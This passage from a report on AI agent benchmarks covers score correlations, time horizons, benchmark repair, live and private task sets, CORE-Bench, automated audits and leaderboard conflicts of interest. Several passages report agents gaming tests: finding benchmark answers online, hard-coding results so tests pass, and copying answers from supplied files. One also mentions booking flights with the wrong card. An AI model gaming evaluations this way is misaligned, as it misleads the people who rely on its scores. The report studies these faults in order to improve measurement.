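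Scores in different domains might rise together partly because they depend on how well agents follow instructions. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to search 1,634 agent logs from a web research benchmark (AssistantBench), a scientific programming benchmark (SciCode) and CORE-Bench. In over 60% of failed attempts at AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent had broken an explicit instruction in its final answer. An agent that follows instructions carefully, which is a useful general ability, will therefore tend to score higher on both benchmarks even if it is no better at research or programming.

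Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking could be another skill that helps in every domain, although agents may also check more often when a task is already going well. Other causes of failure, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, had little to do with ability. Agents met such obstacles in about 40% of failed attempts.

Agents took different shortcuts in different domains. On AssistantBench, they found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On the two programming benchmarks, some wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In customer service, some booked flights with the wrong credit card, which is much more harmful than most failed web searches.

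These results are from October 2025, and newer models have overtaken all nine. The finding about general scaffolds has held up least well. The general scaffold of Gupta and colleagues has since matched or beaten most published scores on software and command-line tasks, so the earlier disadvantage may have come from the particular scaffold tested or from weaker models. The benefit of extra computation still depends on the task, as McFadyen and colleagues found when they raised token limits.

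### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Instead of averaging percentages, researchers can estimate a model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, does this with an equation of the form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−k × (ability − difficulty)])

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The value k sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's capability index uses a statistical model of this kind to combine many benchmarks. It can compare two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used. Researchers can also add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, without starting a new scale.

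The index assumes that each model has a single ability and does not test whether this is true. A model that is excellent at code and poor at web tasks gets a value in between, which depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are in the index. The equation also assumes that a sufficiently able model can score 100%, so tasks with faulty graders count as very hard. Contamination raises the ability estimate as well as the original scores.

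Epoch AI acknowledges a similar limit to its finding that progress has sped up. The three measures that accelerated, including the index, mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate how long an expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to each agent's results. The curve can be written as:

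chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's running time, which is usually much shorter.

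*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The post's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

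One reason is that METR's earlier tasks had become too easy. METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set was nearly saturated by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Longer tasks also take a lot of work to calibrate, since timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

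Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain, especially for long tasks that nobody has completed. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in these estimates could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

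Even a reliable doubling time doesn't show that ability grows at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

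*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. This affects claims about the speed of progress, such as METR's assessment, described in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment is based partly on faster progress on Epoch AI's index. A higher index value is good evidence that a model is better, but "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if each point represents the same amount of improvement.

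Horizons also don't transfer easily between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, using less reliable data. Horizons differed more than 100-fold, from an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks to about two minutes on OSWorld and WebArena. A software horizon would have been a very poor guide to web use at the time, though agents have since improved greatly on both benchmarks.

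The November update also found uneven results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from different definitions of a task and of success, but it is too large for a benchmark horizon to be used as a forecast of what an agent can do at work.

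### One ability or shared progress?

High correlations between scores in different domains could mean that models have a general ability, such as planning or noticing mistakes, that helps in all of them. They could also arise because developers improve many separate skills at once. Each new model tends to have more training data, more computing power and more practice in every domain, so it beats older models across domains even if its skills are unrelated.

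This effect can be strong. Suppose coding and web scores both rise by 20 points a year, and each model also differs from the trend by about 5 points in each domain, independently. The two scores would have a correlation of about 0.92 among models released evenly over three years, but only about 0.08 among models released in the same three months. The three-year correlation correctly suggests that a newer model will usually be better at both, but it would be useless for choosing a web agent from this month's coding leaderboard.

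Existing studies only partly rule this out. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so the difference between those periods can't be the whole explanation. But their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at many separate tasks. Kearns adjusted for size but not for release date or the amount of training data.

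A more direct test would be to train a model further in one domain, such as coding, and see whether it also improves at web tasks, games and database questions. Gains in all of them would be evidence of a general ability, especially if the tasks used different tools and graders. However, Shibaev and colleagues found that training some smaller models in code repair often made them worse at other programming tasks, though those tests changed the format as well as the task.

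Without training new models, researchers could test whether coding scores predict web scores among models of similar age, size and training. They would need about 85 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Leading developers release far fewer than that in a quarter, so researchers would have to combine several quarters and compare each model's scores with the averages for the quarter it was released in.

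## How are benchmarks repaired, refreshed and replaced?

Combining scores from several quarters works only if the benchmark stays the same, but maintainers often have good reasons to change it. They can repair faulty tasks, keep adding new ones, hide the tasks, or replace the whole set with a harder one.

| Strategy | What it fixes | What it breaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | faulty tasks and graders | comparison with old scores | expert review and reruns of old agents |
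| Live updates | memorised answers | comparison between months | new environments and runs for every batch |
| Private tasks | tuning to the tasks | checks by outsiders | a trusted party to run every test |
| Replacement | tied scores | the long-term record | writing a new set of tasks |

### Repairs and version numbers

A benchmark often keeps its name even when a repair changes what its scores mean. SWE-bench Verified nominally has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI runs only 484 because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. Epoch notes that GPT-5's published score used 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489, though Anthropic later fixed and used all 500. The SWE-bench team has also been correcting tasks.

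These differences can change a score as much as a new model can. An agent that passes 380 of 477 tasks scores 79.7%. If the 23 missing tasks count as failures, it scores 76.0% out of 500. This 3.7-point gap is slightly wider than the spread in scores among the top ten agents that Dong and colleagues examined.

A version number at least lets readers see that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. To find out how much a revision shifts scores, maintainers have to run several agents on both versions, not just one, as WebArena Verified did.

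### How a live benchmark gathers tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues automated every step of gathering tasks for SWE-rebench. They began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 projects written mostly in Python. They applied filters like SWE-bench's and kept only pull requests that resolved a single issue and touched no more than 15 files, which left about 153,400 candidates.

Next, a language model reads each project's installation files and proposes up to three sets of instructions for getting the project running. If an installation fails, the model revises the instructions using the error messages. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Software then runs the new tests with and without the original fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes every failing test pass and breaks none of the others. The process produced 21,336 tasks, and the first benchmark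 used 294 of them.

These checks confirm that the reference solution passes, but not that other correct solutions would. The team therefore trained a model on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether a task's tests were fair and its issue was clear, and tried it on 413 further examples. Its predictions about the tests matched the human ratings 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common rating. Its predictions about the issue matched 79% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving the more common rating. The model's labels are weak protection against the faults that OpenAI's reviewers found in Verified, and every new batch of tasks can bring more such faults.

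Since February 2026, the maintainers have supplied some tasks with the names and descriptions of the functions that the tests call, according to the leaderboard's page, SWE-rebench (2026). This prevents failures like the one in the Pylint task. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) takes automation further, presenting 32,079 tasks in 20 languages with no manual checking.

### Comparing models tested in different months

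The same models can score very differently from one month to the next. AI-Radar (2026), a trade site, reported most of the January scores below, and the rest come from the leaderboard page.

| System | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
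| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

The rise of 13 to 21 points in a month came from changes to the tasks and the maintainers' scaffold, not from better models. The maintainers removed an 80-step limit and some worked examples from the scaffold. Claude Code, which has its own scaffold, rose by only 5.5 points, so the scaffold changes may account for much of the rise, though the samples are too small to be sure.

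GPT-5.4 scored 62.8% on the February tasks, 2.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. It would appear to lead by 11.1 points if its February score were compared with Claude Opus 4.6's January score.

The best comparison therefore uses the same tasks for both models, and the leaderboard lets readers choose a range of dates for this purpose. When no shared tasks exist, models tested in both months can serve as anchors:

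gap ≈ (new model − anchors' average, later month) − (old model − anchors' average, earlier month)

The other six models that ran in the standard scaffold averaged 42.4% in January and 58.7% in February. Opus 4.6 was 9.3 points above their average in January and GPT-5.4 was 4.1 points above it in February, so GPT-5.4 trails Opus 4.6 by an estimated 5.2 points. The direct comparison gives a gap of 2.5 points, so the estimate is rough, but it ranks the two models correctly. Using a single anchor model would be riskier, since GLM-5 alone would give an estimated gap of 9.6 points.

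Anchors also cost money, and maintainers eventually drop them. SWE-rebench retired GPT-5.1-Codex and nine other models or settings in March 2026. A newer model may also have seen the tasks it shares with an older one during training. GPT-5.4 came out in March, after the February tasks existed, so its score could in principle include some memorised fixes. Only tasks newer than both models avoid this, and using them means running the old model again.

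Small batches make all of this less certain. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 an error of 0.66 points, but that covers only the variation between five runs on the same 57 tasks. Choosing 57 other tasks could move the score by about 6 points. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a move to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May. This reduces the error for a typical score from about 6.5 points to 4.7, but some tasks are months old when the results appear. According to Andriushchenko's *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (2026), the full set had 860 tasks by June, enough for fairly precise scores, but many of them are older than the newest models.

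### Private tasks and harder replacements

Hiding the tasks prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but nobody outside Scale AI can easily check whether the held-out tasks have similar faults.

A hidden test set also becomes less secret with use. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes how every submission to a leaderboard leaks information about the test set. Limiting submissions slows the leak but means that fewer agents get a score.

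Scores on developers' internal benchmarks are the hardest to check. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or testing other companies' models. Without knowing the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain could be due to chance.

When the top scores are nearly equal, many evaluators stop using the old tasks. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models in September 2026, when the top three models were within 0.8 points of each other. A harder benchmark spreads the scores out again. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 new software tasks, and their scores ranged from about 32% to 67.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

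Pigott chose the final tasks partly because current models did poorly on them, a common practice in new benchmarks, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection. Selecting for difficulty also tends to let in faulty tasks, because models fail impossible tasks as well as hard ones. Any model used to select the tasks is at a disadvantage too, because some of its failures during selection were bad luck. The new spread in scores may not last long, given how rapidly scores rose on SWE-Bench Pro.

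### What CORE-Bench could still measure

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues argue against this habit, which they call "retire-and-replace". They study CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce one or more results of a published paper using its code and data. Nicholas Carlini had built a scaffold that scored close to 100% once he corrected a few grading errors by hand. Instead of writing harder tasks, Nadgir and colleagues examined what the agents had done.

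The researchers had a language model search the agents' logs for suspicious passes and unfair failures, then read the flagged logs and all logs of failed attempts themselves. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers or questions nobody could answer. Another 20 had shortcuts, typically an answer in a file supplied with the code, which the agent could copy without running anything.

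Nadgir and colleagues say such problems are hard to find earlier because weaker agents seldom get far enough to encounter them. That is convincing for shortcuts that only a capable agent would notice, but a careful reader could find a wrong reference answer from the start, without running an agent.

Scores stayed high on the repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks, including 10 new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39 in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, and five other combinations of model and settings each completed 38. The old high scores therefore didn't depend mainly on the faults.

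With only 39 tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval is 91.0% to 100% for a perfect score and 86.8% to 99.5% for a score of 97.4%. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish an agent that fails on one paper in twelve from one that hardly ever fails.

The team also built 19 tasks, 17 of them from physics, engineering and economics, to test whether the ability carries over to other fields. Twelve configurations of OpenAI's Codex scored between 84.2% and 100%, averaging 90.8% compared with 94.0% on v1.1. There is no sign of a collapse, but the lowest score, 16 of 19, has a confidence interval from 62.4% to 94.5%, so a considerable drop is still possible. In the last round of cleaning, the researchers checked only the tasks that agents had failed. They removed five tasks and regraded another, which could only raise the scores.

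The scaffold made the largest difference. GPT-5.4 at medium effort completed 37 of the 39 tasks (94.9%) with Codex and 20 (51.3%) with CORE-Agent, and the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4, so a leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would have ranked the two models far apart.

This may be because GPT-5.4 often gave up on the paper's code in CORE-Agent and read a number off a picture of a chart instead. The logs show that it did this in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Across all the scaffolds, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote it. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches.

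Some of the 44-point gap may come from a fault in the test set-up. In one task, CORE-Agent's data folder was empty because its links led to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 found similar broken links in the same scaffold, repaired them and passed. The benchmark isn't meant to test whether a model can repair broken links, though that is a useful skill.

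Agents with equal accuracy also differed in price. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high effort and cost about 60% less. When five agents attempted the tasks five more times each, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. None of the five assessed its own work accurately. They passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong.

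Finally, the team measured whether an agent helps people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. They took 2.11 times as long without the agent. The true difference may be larger, since five of the sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit. However, the participants were co-authors who knew when they had help, and nobody checked whether their results were correct.

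The study makes a good case for keeping a saturated benchmark in use. A company choosing between agents that can all do a job will care about price and consistency, and Ehrenberg reports that Senior SWE-Bench now shows performance at different effort levels and over three attempts. The study's case against harder benchmarks is weaker, because a developer can't learn whether next year's model is more capable from tasks that this year's model already completes.

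### Auditing by language models

Reading logs takes time and requires agents that have already attempted the tasks. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested whether a language model could find faults by reading the benchmark itself. For each task, their tool, BenchGuard, gives the model the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment description. The model works out what the task requires, then checks whether the other parts match those requirements. It reports each possible fault with evidence, a severity and a confidence level, and people decide whether the fault is real.

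On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, this turned up 12 faults that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. In one, the instruction names a file of heart recordings but the reference solution reads a different file. In another, the agent must write drugs as chemical formulas in a text code, but the grader looks for a drug's ordinary name. Nine subject experts had helped check these tasks before publication.

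Those 12 faults came from the tool's own audits, so they can't show how many it missed. A second, more informative test compared the tool's findings with experts' revisions to 17 of 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly. Five models together identified 20 and came close on three more. The whole audit cost $14.38.

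Using five models also produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates. On the revised tasks, between 23% and 47% of each model's reports matched an expert's issue exactly. Some of the others identified real problems that the experts had missed. For example, all five models noticed that one reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. The researchers sorted the 272 unmatched reports in under an hour and found five likely new problems. Four of the six researchers are affiliated with Phylo, the company that published the experts' revisions, so the team wasn't wholly independent of the revisions it used to judge the models.

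The detection rate may not apply to the benchmarks in this report's four domains. Tu and colleagues didn't test the tool on web benchmarks or on repairs to existing software projects. The AI reviewer that Zhu and Choi used on BIRD's training questions missed most of the errors that experts found. OpenAI had agents and engineers diagnose suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and their judgments overlapped in 74% of cases.

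Newer models are probably much better at auditing. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models detect errors planted in economics papers, and found that the detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. A similar rate for benchmarks is possible but unproven, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the unstated assumptions in benchmarks. Even so, automated audits are cheap enough that new benchmarks should have one before publication.

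### Rules for leaderboards

Ganhotra proposes a single rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people checked the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what they did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, and criticises OpenAI for publishing its audit results without the verdict on each task.

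Because the verdicts are missing, outsiders can't recalculate old scores without the broken tasks or dispute a particular decision. But a published audit trail can also reveal the answers. For example, a list of the names that hidden tests require would help an honest agent but also give developers something to train on. For private tasks, a sensible compromise would be to show the full record to an outside reviewer and publish it when the benchmark is retired. The second score also depends on who defines "cleaner", and OpenAI's agents and engineers disagreed about how many of Pro's tasks were broken.

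Akhtar and colleagues focus on what happens after a benchmark is published. They want leaderboards to show uncertainty and the spread of the top scores, maintainers to refresh tasks or rotate hidden ones, and benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a task set. Deciding in advance prevents a company from calling a benchmark flawed only when its own model falls behind.

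Choosing a trigger for retirement is difficult. A fixed cut-off on the saturation index would be fairly arbitrary, because the index depends so much on its settings, and could have retired CORE-Bench before anyone found the shortcuts. A better trigger would start an audit, and the decision about retirement would wait for its results.

OpenAI proposes that experienced developers write tasks specifically to test models, instead of adapting old pull requests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* comes close to this. Practising engineers wrote each request, with a median length of 148 words, and the reference solutions took a median of 471 lines. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched project or a change with no effect. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly score extra trial patches, including different correct solutions and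 deliberately lazy ones.

This tests directly for false passes and false fails, which SWE-bench never did. But more than half of the tasks lack the extra patches, so nobody has confirmed in this way that their graders accept a different correct solution. Benchmarks written by experts can still have faults, as ScienceAgentBench does. Pigott released 24 tasks and kept 76 private, so outsiders can check only about a quarter of them.

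### Who pays, and who does the auditing

Running the models often costs far less than expert time. If the prices on SWE-rebench's leaderboard are for one attempt, five attempts at each of the 57 February tasks would cost about $320 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $6,700 for all 34 systems. Older runs on Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard cost between $4.72 and $477.65 each. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took maintainers over 40 hours each, which adds up to at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

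Few organisations will pay to maintain a benchmark without expecting something in return. Nebius, a cloud computing company, runs SWE-rebench. Scale AI, Snorkel AI and Vetto sell tasks or data to AI developers, so they benefit when an old benchmark looks broken and a new one looks hard. Charities and universities funded the CORE-Bench study, but OpenAI supplied computing credit for it. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they do affect which faults people look for. Maintenance also attracts less money than a new benchmark that carries its maker's name.

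The conflict is more serious when the auditor's own models are on the leaderboard, because an audit can favour one model even if every correction is right. Suppose agents A and B each fail 100 of 500 tasks, with 60 failures in common, and the grader was wrong about 30% of each agent's failures, including the shared ones. A's developer audits only the tasks that A failed. The corrections give A 30 more passes but B only 18, because B's other 40 failures were not audited. A now scores 86.0% and B scores 83.6%, although they are equally good.

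OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that its o3 model often failed. This biased selection did not distort the ranking, because OpenAI used the results to judge the benchmark, not to correct scores. OpenAI has more of a stake in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, where its GPT-5.6 Sol trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The audit's findings are credible largely because both Datacurve and Dan and colleagues also found many faulty tasks.

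Simple precautions would make such agreement less necessary. Auditors can review a random sample of passes and failures from every agent, without knowing which agent produced them, and publish each verdict. Someone without a model on the leaderboard can settle disputes. SWE-bench already marks the results that its own team ran or checked, and Willison welcomed its February 2026 rerun of current models because the scores didn't come from the companies that made them. He also noted that the official leaderboard is seldom updated.
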